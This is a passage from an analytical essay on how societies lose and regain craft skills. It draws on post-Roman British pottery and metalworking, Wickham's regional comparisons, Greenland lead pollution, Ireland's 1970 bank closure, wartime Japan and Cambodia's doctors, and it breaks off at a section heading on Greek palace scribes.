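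Another error comes from how few objects survive. Suppose a craft leaves r datable finds per year on average, scattered at random. The chance of finding nothing from T years in which the craft was still going is

P = e^(−rT)

If a craft leaves an average of one find for every ten years of work, there is only a 5% chance of finding nothing from thirty years in which it continued, so a gap that long means it has probably ended. If the craft has shrunk until it leaves one find every fifty years, the chance is 55%, and the same gap is only weak evidence that it ended. Roman ironworks left huge slag heaps, so archaeologists can be confident that mass production stopped, but much less confident that small-scale smelting by households did too.

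### Pottery after the coins

Part of the gap in the fifth-century pottery record exists because evidence went unpublished. When Gerrard asked pottery specialists in the early 2000s, a surprising number thought they had evidence of people making or using Romano-British pottery after 400. Many of them worked for commercial excavation firms and had neither the time nor the money to write it up. *Romano-British Pottery in the Fifth Century* (Gerrard 2016) introduced a collection of papers meant to publish some of this material. It distinguishes pots made in the fifth century from older ones still in use or kept as heirlooms.

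In *The End of Roman Pottery Production in Southern Britain*, Lyne (2016) argues that parts of Britain kept a full or partial money economy into at least the second quarter of the fifth century. If so, groups of pottery that archaeologists had dated to about 370–410 would extend to 430 or 440. Some potters apparently kept making Roman-style pots until the middle of the century, but on a much smaller scale. At Dorchester-upon-Thames, they were still making one type of dish with raised bosses when Anglo-Saxon potters arrived and copied it.

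Lyne's redating also affects other objects. Archaeologists had dated certain buckles and strap-ends to the last years of the fourth century, but he thinks British soldiers may have worn them in the early fifth. If the date scholars take from the coins in a pit is a generation too early, their dates for the pots, buckles and graves based on those coins will be too. A region can then seem deserted after about 400 because the objects people used there in the fifth century have been dated to the fourth.

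His case for money is weaker than his case for pottery. It relies partly on the few late bronze coins, which travellers could have brought. But bronze has little value as metal, so people who went on hoarding the coins probably expected somebody to accept them as payment.

In western Cornwall, potters seem to have kept working throughout the fifth century, using clay from the local gabbro rock (Bidwell 2016, *Fifth Century Pottery in Devon and North East Cornwall*). Very little of their pottery reached south Devon. Most of Devon had relied on pots from south Devon and Dorset, and Bidwell can't yet date when people there stopped using pottery. The Cornish potters probably depended less on distant customers, which may be why they lasted.

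*The Perils of Periodization* (Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on how potters lost their skills. It collects what it calls "slightly odd pots" from Baldock and elsewhere. These are recognisably Roman and often wheel-made, but the shape matches no known type, the clay comes from the wrong place, or the pot is lopsided or badly finished. At Bestwall Quarry in Dorset, some of the last pots were made from poorly prepared clay, others were badly fired, and the clay lining in the kilns was clumsily made.

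These pots are more likely to be local replacements for goods that no longer reached the town than old pots of poor quality. Households in fourth-century Baldock had also used a lot of shell-tempered pottery from north Bedfordshire. If people in the fifth century had only been using up old stock, some of that pottery should be among the finds from that period, but it seems to be missing.

Wheel-made pots became rare, "perhaps in the 420s or 430s", and handmade ones replaced them. Some potters still copied Roman shapes, including the ring-shaped foot and flanged rim, which are easy to form on a wheel but awkward to make by hand. This comes close to the evidence that was missing for Russian textiles, because these potters had clay, fire and a wish for the Roman form but did not use the Roman method. They may have known how to throw pots but had no wheel. The lack of a wheel is a harder explanation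 to apply to a beaker from Alton in Hampshire, whose maker attempted a Roman shape while apparently knowing very little about potting.

Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming call the decline "as much a crisis of training as it was an economic crisis". This fits Smith's account of the nailers, in which a smaller market gives the next apprentice less practice. Fitzpatrick-Matthews and Fleming also allow for changes in taste and for immigrants from the Continent, who had begun to settle in parts of Britain by the 420s and made pots by hand in their own tradition. Archaeologists often call handmade pots of this period "Anglo-Saxon" even when the clay and some of the techniques are Roman, so they count evidence that the Roman craft survived as evidence that it was replaced.

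The exact dates are uncertain. A few of the odd pots come from layers with independent dating evidence, such as the demolition layer of a building at Shadwell in London, which contained sherds of a Palestinian jar of 400–600. Others are dated late largely because of how they look, but an unskilled potter could have made a lopsided beaker in 380. Fleming's own work shows how much the dates can change. In 2012 she dated the disappearance of hobnailed boots and nailed coffins to the last two decades of the fourth century, but *The Perils of Periodization* describes a fifth-century grave at Baldock that had both.

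These revisions change the estimated speed of the loss far more than how long it lasted. If potters gave up the wheel by 410, they did so within about eight years of the last large supplies of bronze and silver coin. If wheel-made pots became rare only in about 430, the change took about 28 years. The wheel was absent until about 700, so the later date shortens its absence only from about 290 years to 270.

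Even the early date would not mean that Britain lost the know-how in 410, because a potter who was twenty when the kilns closed could have lived into the 440s and taught someone at any point before then. On either chronology, output was probably lost by the 430s, and the know-how between then and the middle of the century or a little later, though no find can date the loss of know-how directly.

### The mud at Aldborough

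Northern England has few of the late coins that archaeologists use for dating further south. *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (Loveluck, Millett and colleagues, 2025) uses metal pollution instead. Aldborough, in North Yorkshire, was a Roman administrative town with large-scale ironworking, beside one of the biggest lead-producing regions in Europe. About 500 metres away, an old channel of the River Ure slowly filled with flood silt, which trapped metal particles from the air.

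The researchers took a core almost six metres long and measured 56 elements in the upper part, in two-centimetre units. They compared the lead, silver and iron with titanium, which comes from natural dust, so that extra soil brought down by a flood would not look like a boom in smelting. They estimated the date at each depth by fitting a statistical model to radiocarbon dates and luminescence dates, which estimate when grains of sediment were last exposed to daylight.

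The results agreed well with written records from 1100 to 1700. Iron pollution dropped at about the time of the Black Death. Lead pollution fell sharply after Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s, when lead salvaged from roofs and pipes flooded the market, and it fell again during the Civil War in the 1640s.

The core's record of the period after Roman rule differs greatly from Fleming's account. Iron pollution dipped slightly in the early to mid fifth century, then rose until the middle of the sixth. It fell sharply over the next fifty years and recovered in the early seventh century. Lead pollution was already low in the late fourth century and declined a little further until the mid fifth. It then rose slightly for about a century before falling along with iron. In the late sixth century, copper, zinc and silver pollution reached their lowest levels in 1,500 years.

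Loveluck and colleagues argue that this rules out a total collapse of the kind they attribute to Fleming, and they suggest that "islands" of metalworking communities survived. Their claim is more cautious than Antiquity's publicity piece, *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025), which presents the core as evidence about metal production across Britain. One core can show that metalworkers remained active around Aldborough, but smelters in Kent or Sussex could still have stopped working.

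The dating is also least certain for the period most important to the argument. Loveluck and colleagues left outlying radiocarbon dates out of their model. One of these, from a depth of 1.02 metres, widens the margin of error for everything between about 345 and 1100. In the model, that depth corresponds to roughly the early sixth century, when iron output was supposedly rising towards its peak. They accept that before the mid to late eleventh century they can identify only major trends over several decades.

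The good match after 1100 is evidence that pollution at Aldborough followed production, but it can't correct the dates of mud from 600 years earlier.

The years from the mid fourth to the early sixth century also occupy only about nine centimetres of the core. Two-centimetre units give four or five measurements for that period, each covering around forty years. Ironworking could therefore have stopped for ten or fifteen years after 410 and restarted without leaving an obvious gap.

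Some of the fifth-century iron pollution may also have come from smiths reworking scrap rather than from smelting. Excavators found plenty of evidence that people in the Roman town forged iron over coal fires. Iron and arsenic rise and fall together in the core only from the early sixth century, a pattern the researchers consider typical of smelting centres. Earlier reworking of scrap would fit both the core and Fleming's evidence of scavenging. Loveluck and colleagues think that small-scale lead smelting continued, though, and they don't separate iron smelting from smithing in their conclusion about the fifth century.

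Tudor smelters cut lead production after 1536 because salvaged lead was cheaper, not because they had forgotten how to smelt it. Fleming's evidence may have a similar explanation. Fifth-century Britain was full of abandoned buildings held together with iron and lead, and a much smaller population of buyers could have relied on metal salvaged from them for generations. Widespread scavenging is therefore good evidence that smelting fell but weak evidence that people had lost the skill.

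The sharp fall after about 550 may have had nothing to do with the end of Roman government. Researchers have found plague DNA in a mid-sixth-century grave in eastern England, and several epidemics struck north-west Europe between the 540s and the 590s. Loveluck and colleagues suggest disease as a possible cause but say this is uncertain. If their dates are right, ironworking recovered within about two generations, so enough people who knew the trade survived or moved in.

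### Dates for each craft

Garden plants are the clearest case of restart loss. The Romans had introduced many fruits, vegetables and herbs that could not survive in Britain without specialist care. Esmonde Cleary explains that growers stopped tending them once the customers had gone, and some species disappeared for a thousand years or more. Even a gardener who remembered how to grow them would have needed seed or cuttings from abroad.

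The evidence on quarrying is more ambiguous. The Harvard Gazette reports that builders took nearly all the stone for early churches from Roman ruins until the eleventh century. With cut stone readily available, masons had little reason to open a quarry even if they knew how.

In the table, "last secure date" means the latest date that doesn't depend on the disputed redating. The table gives a range where the evidence doesn't support a single date.

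| Craft | Last secure date | Return | What Britain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery in lowland Britain | About 400–410; probably the 420s or 430s on the revised dating | About 700 | Output, then know-how |
| Gabbro-clay pottery in western Cornwall | Probably still in production around 500 | No break known in the fifth century | Nothing in the fifth century |
| Large-scale iron smelting in lowland Britain | Late 300s; almost gone between 400 and 420 | More smelting in the 600s; commercial scale by the mid 700s | Output, and probably the ability to restart at scale; some know-how survived |
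| Ironworking around Aldborough | About 550, with a wide margin of error | Early 600s | Output |
| Smithing with scrap iron | No break | No break | The craft survived |
| Building in mortared stone or brick | Some time in the 400s | "Centuries later" | Probably know-how |
| Quarrying building stone | Within a generation or so of 400 | By the 1000s for churches | Output; know-how uncertain |
| Many introduced garden plants | Early 400s | Over 1,000 years later for some | The ability to restart, for lack of plants; probably know-how later |
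| Plank making, tanning and commercial butchery | Within a generation or so of 400 | No firm date | Output; know-how uncertain |

Wheel-made pottery is the only case with reasonably good evidence both that production ended and that people failed to reproduce the old product. Even this loss was local. Potters on the Continent still used the wheel, as the bottle at Sutton Hoo shows, so people in Britain could have relearned the skill without reinventing it. They did not do so for more than two centuries, probably because a potter who brought a wheel across the Channel would have found too few customers.

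## Why losses differed across the Roman world

Northern Gaul lost its Roman army in the same century as Britain, yet its potters kept selling good tableware while British potters stopped using the wheel. The same state had failed on both sides of the Channel, so its failure can't by itself explain why Britain's losses came faster. Wickham (2004), in *Sobre la mutación socioeconómica de larga duración en Occidente durante los siglos* ("On Long-Term Socio-Economic Change in the West"), looks for other causes by comparing northern Gaul, Italy and Tunisia between 400 and 800.

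### Four regions between 400 and 700

By the early fifth century northern Gaul took little part in Mediterranean trade and mainly supplied the troops on the Rhine. That frontier was gone by about 450, and the north had no firm central government until Clovis, king of the Franks, restored one in the 480s. Potters then sold their wares over shorter distances, but they went on making Argonne ware, the main red tableware, throughout the sixth century and Mayen ware for hundreds of years. A new type of fine pottery appeared in the late fifth century and sold over a radius of at least 100 kilometres.

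Wickham thinks much of the wealth of seventh-century aristocrats between the Seine and the Rhine had survived the invasions, although landowners there abandoned their villas between 350 and 450. The region's private documents, which begin in the seventh century, describe aristocrats with estates scattered over vast areas, richer than any known since the Roman Empire. He thinks landowners may have abandoned the villas because tastes changed in a region used to soldiers, rather than because they were ruined.

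Italy's losses began when the Vandals took Carthage in 439. African grain and oil, mostly collected as tax, had fed Rome, and Times Higher Education's *A peasantry in search of a lord and protector* notes that the Vandals also turned the grain fleet into a navy. After 450, African oil jars and tableware became scarce in inland Italy, and potters in several places began making imitations. Italy in 530 was poorer and more divided into local economies, but Wickham reserves the word "crisis" for the Gothic war of 536–554 and the Lombard conquest that began in 568–569. By 605 Italy was divided into about ten separate territories. Villas disappeared during the sixth century, townspeople built more in wood, and pots travelled less far.

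Wooden houses rot, so a countryside can look emptier to surveyors than it was. In ACOUP's *Collections*, the historian Bret Devereaux cites a survey near Rome in which the number of sites fell by three-quarters. He accepts that surveyors easily miss households with wooden walls and few pots, but thinks the decline across the West is too large and consistent for missed households to explain all of it.

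Some trade, coinage and regional industry survived in the western Mediterranean, but Ward-Perkins cautions that the region had started from a much higher level than Britain and may have fallen just as far.

Tunisia exported grain, olive oil, probably cloth, and African Red Slip, a red tableware used all round the Mediterranean. The Vandal conquest stopped the tax shipments to Rome but had little immediate effect on the countryside, which was stable until late in the sixth century. Output of African Red Slip was clearly falling after 550 and ended in the late seventh century. The region was therefore already in decline when the Arabs conquered it in 647–698. Recovery took more than a century, and Tunisia never regained the economic complexity it had in the fifth century.

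Archaeologists date Tunisian farms by this tableware, so a drop in pottery production can be mistaken for a drop in population. Around Segermes, the countryside seems to empty just as the local pottery centre at Sidi Khalifa got into difficulty. The farmers may have left, or they may have stayed and stopped buying plates that archaeologists can date. A good number of sixth-century sites have small amounts of glazed pottery from the ninth and tenth centuries, which suggests people stayed at some of them.

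The Roman state survived in the eastern Mediterranean, and most of the damage came later. Wickham finds that the coasts of the Aegean, Syria and Palestine suffered most when the East lost its political unity after 610. The number of shipwrecks there fell modestly in the fourth and fifth centuries, recovered in the sixth and fell more strongly after 650.

| Region | Break in taxes or army supply | Main losses | What continued |
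|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Gaul | By about 450 | Villas by 450; shorter sales distances for pottery | Argonne ware through the 500s; Mayen ware for centuries |
| Italy | From 439 | Inland imports after 450; villas in the 500s; worst damage 536–605 | Local pottery; towns as political centres |
| Tunisia | Shipments to Rome from 439, though rulers still taxed locally | Tableware output after 550, ending in the late 600s | Farming on some sites |
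| Eastern Mediterranean | After 610 | Coastal trade in the 600s | Trade within Egypt |

### Coins and cattle

Boehm and Chaney (2026), in *Trade and the End of Antiquity*, use coins to compare the regions on a single scale. Coins move in the opposite direction to goods, so the mix of mints in a hoard is evidence of who was buying from whom. Boehm and Chaney gathered data on almost half a million coins, about 270,000 with a known mint and date, and used a model of trade to estimate consumption in thirteen regions for each twenty-year period.

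Boehm and Chaney's estimates for the Byzantine heartlands (roughly Greece, Turkey and Cyprus) are stable from the late fourth century to the early seventh and then fall, which broadly agrees with the shipwreck evidence. Their estimate that consumption in Francia and Germania dropped steeply at about the time the western empire fell is harder to reconcile with the pottery, because Argonne potters in northern Gaul were still in business then.

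The method may be responsible for these differences, because a village that exchanges pots for grain without coins will look poor. In the basic model, Francia and Germania's share of total consumption grows about 25,000-fold between 460–620 and 700–900, which is not believable as a real change in consumption. Allowing for barter reduces this to about sevenfold, and Boehm and Chaney consider that version the most credible. Their estimate for north-west Africa, which includes Tunisia, changes from a fall to a rise if they use only gold and silver coins, so it doesn't help settle what happened there.

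Animal bones provide evidence about farming that doesn't depend on trade. According to Ward-Perkins's figures, which Devereaux quotes on ACOUP, the average cow stood 115.5 cm tall in the pre-Roman Iron Age, 120 cm in the Roman period and 112 cm in the early Middle Ages. Devereaux takes the later decline as a sign that farmers were short of food themselves and underfed their cattle. But the periods are too long to date the decline, and the averages don't distinguish between regions. Average height could also fall if farmers kept more cows and fewer oxen.

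Human height shows how unreliable such evidence can be. Devereaux originally used a graph in which thigh bones got shorter in the fifth century, then added a note that a larger study had found the opposite, with people becoming shorter as the Roman population grew and taller as it shrank. The researchers blamed the shorter heights on disease in a crowded, well-connected empire. Burial customs may also have distorted the sample, since rich Romans were often cremated and left no bones to measure.

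The number of animal bones found in Italy gives a better date for the decline. It is high for the fourth and early fifth centuries, falls fastest between 450 and 550, and is close to zero by 650. This is consistent with the evidence from pottery and villas, though some of the fall may reflect the difficulty of dating later rubbish.

### Lead in the Greenland ice

Silver production, a major Roman industry, shrank long before any of this. The silver came largely from ores that also contained lead. At Rio Tinto in Spain, smelters heated the crushed ore to about 1,200°C for some ten hours, and part of the lead escaped into the air. Some of it drifted to Greenland and settled on the snow.

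McConnell, Wilson and colleagues measured lead along more than 400 metres of Greenland ice core for *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (2018). They took over 21,000 readings and dated the layers to within a year or two. They then used a model of winds, rain and snow to estimate how much lead Europe had emitted.

Lead emissions peaked in the first century AD, when they averaged about 1,100 tonnes a year, and stayed high until the 160s. They dropped when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, reached the empire in 165. Andrew Wilson, one of the researchers, says in the University of Oxford's *Lead pollution in Greenland ice shows rise and fall of ancient European* that the high emissions ended "exactly at that time". The lowest levels came during the political crisis of 235–284, which included another severe epidemic. The first major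 recovery was in about 750, when mines were active at Melle in France and in Derbyshire.

Pollution in the ice was much lower in AD 500 than in AD 100, but the fall began three centuries before the western empire ended in 476, when the empire still had an army, courts and tax collectors. Comparing only those two dates would miss this and could lead someone to blame the fall on the empire's end. Before blaming a failed institution for the loss of an industry, one has to check that the industry was not already shrinking.

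The ice is also a poor guide to the whole economy. McConnell and colleagues estimate that a tonne of lead emitted in Greece left about a seventh as much in Greenland as a tonne from southern Spain, while a tonne from mines just east of the Rhine could leave five times as much as the Spanish tonne. A shift in mining from Germany to Greece would therefore look like a collapse in the ice record. Estimates of total emissions could be wrong by a factor of two, although this matters less for the timing.

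Plague killed miners, drove others away and reduced the number of customers, but these losses don't easily explain five centuries of low output. Changes in the coinage probably contributed. By the later third century the main silver coin contained less than 4% silver, and until the mid-fourth century the state relied mostly on gold and copper-alloy coins. Less demand for silver would have meant less smelting, though a shortage of silver could equally have forced the change in coinage.

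Other trade held up much better than lead. Wrecks carrying jars of wine and oil become rarer from the second century, partly because merchants switched to wooden barrels, which decay on the seabed. But when Wilson counted only ships carrying stone, traffic seemed to stay at first-century levels until about 400. Tunisia was also prospering in 400, after more than two centuries of low lead emissions.

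### Taxes, armies and landowners

Wickham's explanation starts with the volume of goods the Roman state moved and bought. The state collected grain and oil from Africa as tax, shipped them to Rome, and kept the Rhine army supplied. *The Big Picture*, a New Republic review of one of his books, uses his phrase "fiscal spine" for these flows. Private trade relied on the same connections, so it was also likely to shrink when the taxes stopped.

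A region's losses depended on who could still buy craft goods. A strong state or a class of rich landowners could keep specialised workshops busy. Without either, peasants kept more of what they grew, but demand was spread across many small households and crafts became simpler.

This is the best available explanation of why Britain and northern Gaul diverged. Wickham thinks conditions in the two regions were similar in the fourth century, yet Gaul kept its rich landowners and acquired rich kings, while far less of the aristocracy seems to have survived in Britain. He infers the Gallic landowners' wealth partly from the pottery he uses it to explain, but the seventh-century documents are separate evidence of that wealth.

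The theory explains Tunisia less well. Wickham compares the regions on four factors: war, the survival of the state, the survival of large estates, and dependence on Mediterranean trade. He points out that simply adding these up would make Italy the worst-hit region, whereas Tunisia's crisis seems to have been deeper. He concludes that Tunisia must have been exceptionally dependent on overseas trade. Because he infers this dependence from the crisis it is meant to explain, the argument would be more convincing with a separate measure, such as the share of Tunisian oil and pottery sold abroad before 439.

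More than a century passed between the last tax shipments to Rome and the clear fall in tableware production. Wickham explains the delay by arguing that merchants kept exporting after the taxes stopped and gradually lost their overseas markets between 450 and 650. That is plausible, but it means the loss of a tax system can take anywhere from a couple of decades to several generations to destroy an industry.

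The pottery trade measures specialised production but can be a bad measure of welfare. Reviews in History's *Framing the Early Middle Ages* explains that Wickham sees bulk trade in pottery and grain as a sign of how much elites could extract from peasants. Farmers may have been better off in some regions with simple local pots. If so, a region could lose many of its capabilities while most people there ate no worse.

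### Insecurity

Ward-Perkins gives violence a larger role. A specialised potter needs safe roads and customers with money, and an invasion can remove both. Production should therefore fail soon after invaders arrive and last longest where they can't reach. World Archaeology's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* summarises his proposed sequence, in which the West collapsed in the fifth century and the Aegean after 600, while the lands beyond the Hellespont (the strait between Europe and Asia) were sheltered from the barbarians.

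Violence explains Italy's losses well, since a slow decline became a crisis when the Gothic war began. Wickham agrees that war directly caused large-scale economic change in Italy, the Balkans and parts of Anatolia. Violence explains much less about Tunisia, where the Vandal conquest had few material effects. Northern Gaul kept its potteries through decades of attacks and political disorder.

Boehm and Chaney found no link between consumption and 297 recorded battles and sieges. This result is only modest evidence against Ward-Perkins, because rich regions could afford more campaigns and because a list of battles leaves out most of the raids and robberies that would deter merchants from travelling.

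### Disease and climate

An epidemic removes customers as well as workers, so by Smith's reasoning it should reduce specialisation. A drought leaves farmers with less to sell and less to spend. But a disaster can explain why regions differed only if it struck some harder than others, or if its timing fits those differences.

The timing of the Justinianic plague of 541–549 and a cold spell between 536 and 560 roughly fits the decline of Tunisian tableware, and both came shortly before the fall in ironworking at Aldborough. They came more than a century too late to explain the loss of British pottery. Wickham is sceptical of explanations that rely on disasters around 540 and calls them popular *dei ex machina*.

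Boehm and Chaney estimate that one year of severe drought in a twenty-year period lowered a region's consumption by 41%, or by about 10% when they allow for barter. They find no link between consumption and local outbreaks of the Justinianic plague. However, they can only compare regions with each other, so they could not detect harm that the plague did equally to all of them.

A smaller population does not necessarily make an economy simpler. After the Black Death, survivors in Europe farmed the best land and their labour was worth more, so their living conditions improved. If plague had the opposite effect in the sixth century, something else must have prevented survivors from trading.

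### What powerful people wanted

In *The Ruin of Roman Britain*, Gerrard argues that Roman Britain ended because the basis of elite power changed, not because of violent cataclysm or economic collapse. The late Roman elite had built its position on *paideia*, the education and manners of a civilian gentleman, which depended on the Roman state. When the state disappeared, power passed to leaders with armed followers, who had less use for villas with mosaic floors. Craftsmen could then lose their best customers even if those customers were still rich.

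This explanation fits the villas of northern Gaul, which disappeared from the militarised frontier region but survived in the more civilian country to the south. It could also explain why Britain lost mortared building, but it is much less convincing for cheap pots. Peasants had used them too, and it's hard to see why they would stop buying them because warlords preferred swords, unless potters had relied on rich customers to stay in business.

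In both Gerrard's account and Wickham's, the end of the state triggers the change, but they differ on whether the elite lost its wealth or spent it on other things. A mosaic-layer would lose work equally fast either way, but a planner who wanted to save the craft would need money in the first case and a new kind of customer in the second.

### Where capabilities lasted longer

Rich buyers near the workshops seem to have made the most difference. They are the clearest advantage that northern Gaul had over Britain, and they also helped in Rome, which was still the largest city in the West when African imports ended in about 700. Craftsmen there took about fifty years to adjust, then began making good glazed pottery. The technique probably came from Constantinople, so Rome's potters needed outside knowledge as well as customers.

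Short supply chains helped Italy. Before the crisis it had many small regional economies, each with its own pottery, and these economies continued in a weaker form when Mediterranean trade failed. Tunisia had built much of its prosperity on selling overseas and had to find customers at home. Local raw materials probably helped for a similar reason, and may be part of why the potters of western Cornwall kept working, although most British potters had also used British clay and still stopped.

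A surviving tax system may have protected the Byzantine heartlands, where consumption held up until the early seventh century. In Tunisia, rulers probably kept collecting taxes for most of the period, but the potteries still closed. Taxes support specialised production only if the state spends them on things that local workshops make, and nobody knows how much of their revenue Tunisia's rulers spent this way.

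These conditions overlapped, and there are too few regions to separate their effects. Northern Gaul had rich landowners, strong kings and little dependence on the Mediterranean, any of which might have kept the Argonne kilns working. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging which of two industries is likely to last longer than for predicting how long either will last.

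## Testing the pattern on other breakdowns

Rome's western regions lost tax revenue, armies and trading partners at roughly the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Four other breakdowns help because different things failed in each. Ireland lost most of its banks in 1970 but kept everything else, which makes it the only one of the four that comes close to a clean experiment. Bombing destroyed many of Japan's factories in the Second World War. Under the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia lost its money and markets as well as most of its doctors. In about 1200 BC, Greece lost the palaces that had employed its scribes.

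### Ireland without banks

An industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks from 1 May to 17 November 1970. These "Associated Banks" had 640 branches and about 60% of the country's deposits, and they did not finish clearing the backlog of cheques until February 1971. Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, describes how people kept trading by writing cheques on the closed banks, and how recipients held the cheques as IOUs.

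Cheques also kept cash moving. Shops and pubs took in notes that they could not deposit, while employers needed notes for wages. So the shops gave employers cash in exchange for cheques, and the notes returned to the shops when workers spent their wages. This depended on knowing who could be trusted to pay. According to Now I Know's *The Check Republic*, the economist Antoin Murphy, who wrote the classic 1978 study of the closure, found that local shops and pubs knew their customers very well. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) quotes a publican near Dublin who held cheques for thousands of pounds, refused strangers, and thought he had kept a few local factories going.

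The Confederation of Irish Industry heard of no firm that had to stop production during the closure. But according to Norman and Zimmerman, 60% of firms had to move staff onto financial chores, and a builder with ten employees said he would otherwise have been hiring thirty. About a fifth of retailers cancelled or postponed investments.

Later writers disagree about what Murphy found. Norman and Zimmerman report he found no evidence of harm to retail sales in 1970, while Krueger reports significant falls in two months out of seven. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, say he found sales significantly below their expected level during the strikes. Murphy's study is therefore unreliable support for the popular claim that Ireland managed perfectly well without banks.

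Ireland also had advantages that another country might lack. Some smaller banks stayed open, and their deposits grew by 70%. Irish shops accepted British pounds at face value, and the amount in circulation rose from about £5 million to about £40 million. People had expected the closure and withdrawn cash, and nobody doubted that the banks were solvent.

Krueger argues that the arrangement could not have lasted much longer. A business can settle its debts when the banks reopen only if

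(1 − f)R + D + C + O ≥ W

where R is the value of the cheques it has received, f the share of them that bounce, D its deposits from before the closure, C its cash, O the overdraft its bank will allow, and W the value of the cheques it has written. R and W grow every week, but D and O do not.

A hypothetical shop receives and writes £1,000 of cheques a week and has £2,000 in deposits, cash and overdraft combined. If 5% of the cheques it receives are bad, it loses £50 a week and can last forty weeks. If 10% are bad, it can last only twenty. The Irish bank closure lasted about twenty-nine weeks, so the shop would have survived it at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

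A worried shopkeeper can write fewer cheques than he takes in, but not everyone can do this at once, because every cheque one person writes goes to someone else. If everyone tries, they buy less from each other, sales fall, and they worry more. Krueger thinks Ireland was getting close to this point. In a central bank survey, about 60% of retailers either would have kept accepting cheques only for a limited time or were unsure to what extent they would have continued.

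Nobody can say when the system would have broken, because the banks reopened first. They then increased lending to the private sector by about a fifth, which covered many cheques that would otherwise have bounced. Even so, bankruptcies were unusually common, and the police were investigating 750 cases of fraud, ten times the usual number.

An earlier three-month closure, in 1966, seems to have done more damage than the popular story suggests. Horgan and colleagues found two official or semi-official forecasts of Irish growth for that year, 3.5% and 3.8%, but the economy grew by only 0.8%. It shrank in the second quarter, when the closure began, and started growing again in the third. Other strikes probably explain some of the shortfall, including a 47-day strike by British seamen, although Irish exports did better than forecast.

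In the 1966 figures, which cover 45 industries, those with larger stocks of materials and goods also kept their output up better. Stocks larger by ten percentage points of yearly output were associated with a decline about one percentage point smaller. Industries that bought more of their materials from outside did worse. These are correlations in a small sample, but they are what one would expect if firms were having trouble paying suppliers. Most firms also kept their workers while output fell, so they could restart easily. Ireland lost output in 1966, but there is little sign of anything worse.

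### Bombed factories in Japan

Japan's manufacturing output fell by 87% between 1941 and 1946, far more than its stock of physical assets did. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2008) cites estimates that the country lost about 25% of its assets between 1935 and 1945, and 34% of its industrial machinery. Destroyed machines can't account for most of the fall in output. Raw materials were running short before the heaviest bombing, and the end of the war presumably also ended many weapons orders.

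Lost suppliers were another part of it. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the effects of the raids, compared output in July 1945 with its peak in October 1944:

| Type of plant | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| Bombed | Nearly three-quarters |
| Not bombed, in a bombed city | Just over half |
| In a city that was not bombed | About a quarter |

An undamaged plant in a bombed city lost about twice as much output as one in an untouched city. The survey found that water, gas, electricity and railways mostly kept working, which suggests that problems at other firms caused the extra loss. Around Tokyo, Kawasaki and Yokohama, the raids destroyed 73% of plants with up to a hundred workers, many of which made components for larger plants. A steelworks in Nagasaki almost stopped making electric steel because an air raid had destroyed the firm that made its carbon electrodes. Post-Soviet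 factories also stopped for lack of a single input, although their suppliers usually still existed.

Japanese manufacturing regained its pre-war peak in the early 1960s, about fifteen years after the low point, but did not return to its pre-war trend until nearly the end of the decade.

Davis and Weinstein tested whether the bombing had permanently rearranged Japanese industry. In some economic models, a city's industry has several stable sizes. Firms stay because their suppliers and customers are nearby, so a big enough shock can push a city below a threshold, after which firms keep leaving until it settles at a smaller size. If there is only one stable size, the city should regain whatever share of national production it lost in the war. Data from 114 cities and eight industries favoured a single stable size. Cities typically recovered their old share of population and manufacturing, and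 even the particular industries they had before. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's internal layout also recovered within five years of the atomic bomb.

These results measure each city's share of Japanese production, which can recover even when a capability doesn't. If manufacturers in every city had lost the ability to make precision lenses, each city could still have regained its old share of the remaining machinery industry. The national output index is better evidence that Japan recovered its capabilities, though it can't show whether particular products disappeared.

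Japan also kept most of the people who knew how to do the work. Bombing killed enormous numbers of people in a few cities, but the median city in the sample had one casualty for every 600 inhabitants. Japan still had a functioning government, under American occupation. Germany offers some evidence of how much that mattered. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, the populations of bombed West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, while those in East Germany followed a different path. The two halves had suffered similar bombing and then got different institutions. But East Germany also lost people to the West and machinery to Soviet reparations, so institutions can't explain the whole difference.

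### Cambodia's doctors

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. They abolished money and markets, emptied the cities and tried to build a society based on farm labour. They banned Western medicine, stripped the hospitals, and killed the medical staff or sent them to work in the fields. Child medics, most of them illiterate, took their place. *Prosecuting Khmer Rouge Medical Practices as Crimes against Humanity* describes officials ordering these children to practise surgery on unwilling patients. As many as two million people, nearly a third of the population, died under the regime.

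Cultural Survival, an organisation that works with indigenous peoples, counts 45 Cambodian doctors who survived, 20 of whom then left the country. That would leave 25 doctors for four to six million people, or one for every 160,000 to 240,000. Cambodia also had 26 pharmacists, 28 dentists and 728 medical students. A doctor quoted by The Rheumatologist says fewer than 20 doctors survived. The figures may differ in whether they include those who left. By either count, Cambodia still had some doctors but could no longer provide medical care on anything like a normal scale.

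Cambodia had built up a medical profession once before, which gives some idea of how long it takes. Many French medical staff left at independence in 1953, and the government founded a medical school that year. Country Studies' *Health and Welfare* records that the first candidates for a doctorate in medicine enrolled in 1958 and that trained Cambodian instructors were available by the late 1960s. Developing Cambodian teaching staff took about fifteen years from the school's founding, in a country mostly at peace.

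The second attempt began quickly, with the medical faculty probably reopening in 1980 and the government sending some of its best students abroad. But The Phnom Penh Post's *Building medical system without foundation* dates the rebuilding of medical infrastructure to the 1990s and describes weak training long afterwards, with students practising on pigs because their laboratory had no human cadavers. Around 2019, Boston University, which helps train family doctors in Cambodia, reported almost 7,100 people per doctor, compared with an average of 1,200 for Southeast Asia.

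Forty years probably overestimates the time needed to replace a destroyed profession. Cambodia was poor, and fighting continued through the 1980s, so it might have had few doctors anyway. The fifteen years after 1953 may be a better guide for a country with reasonable security and foreign help. In both periods Cambodians could learn from doctors elsewhere, which would not be possible if a skill had died out everywhere.

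No one can say, either, how many doctors Cambodia would have lost if the Khmer Rouge had abolished money but left doctors alone. The former Soviet republics offer a partial answer. They lost their planners and their common currency without a campaign to kill professionals, and many had begun to recover within a decade.

### The palace scribes of Greece

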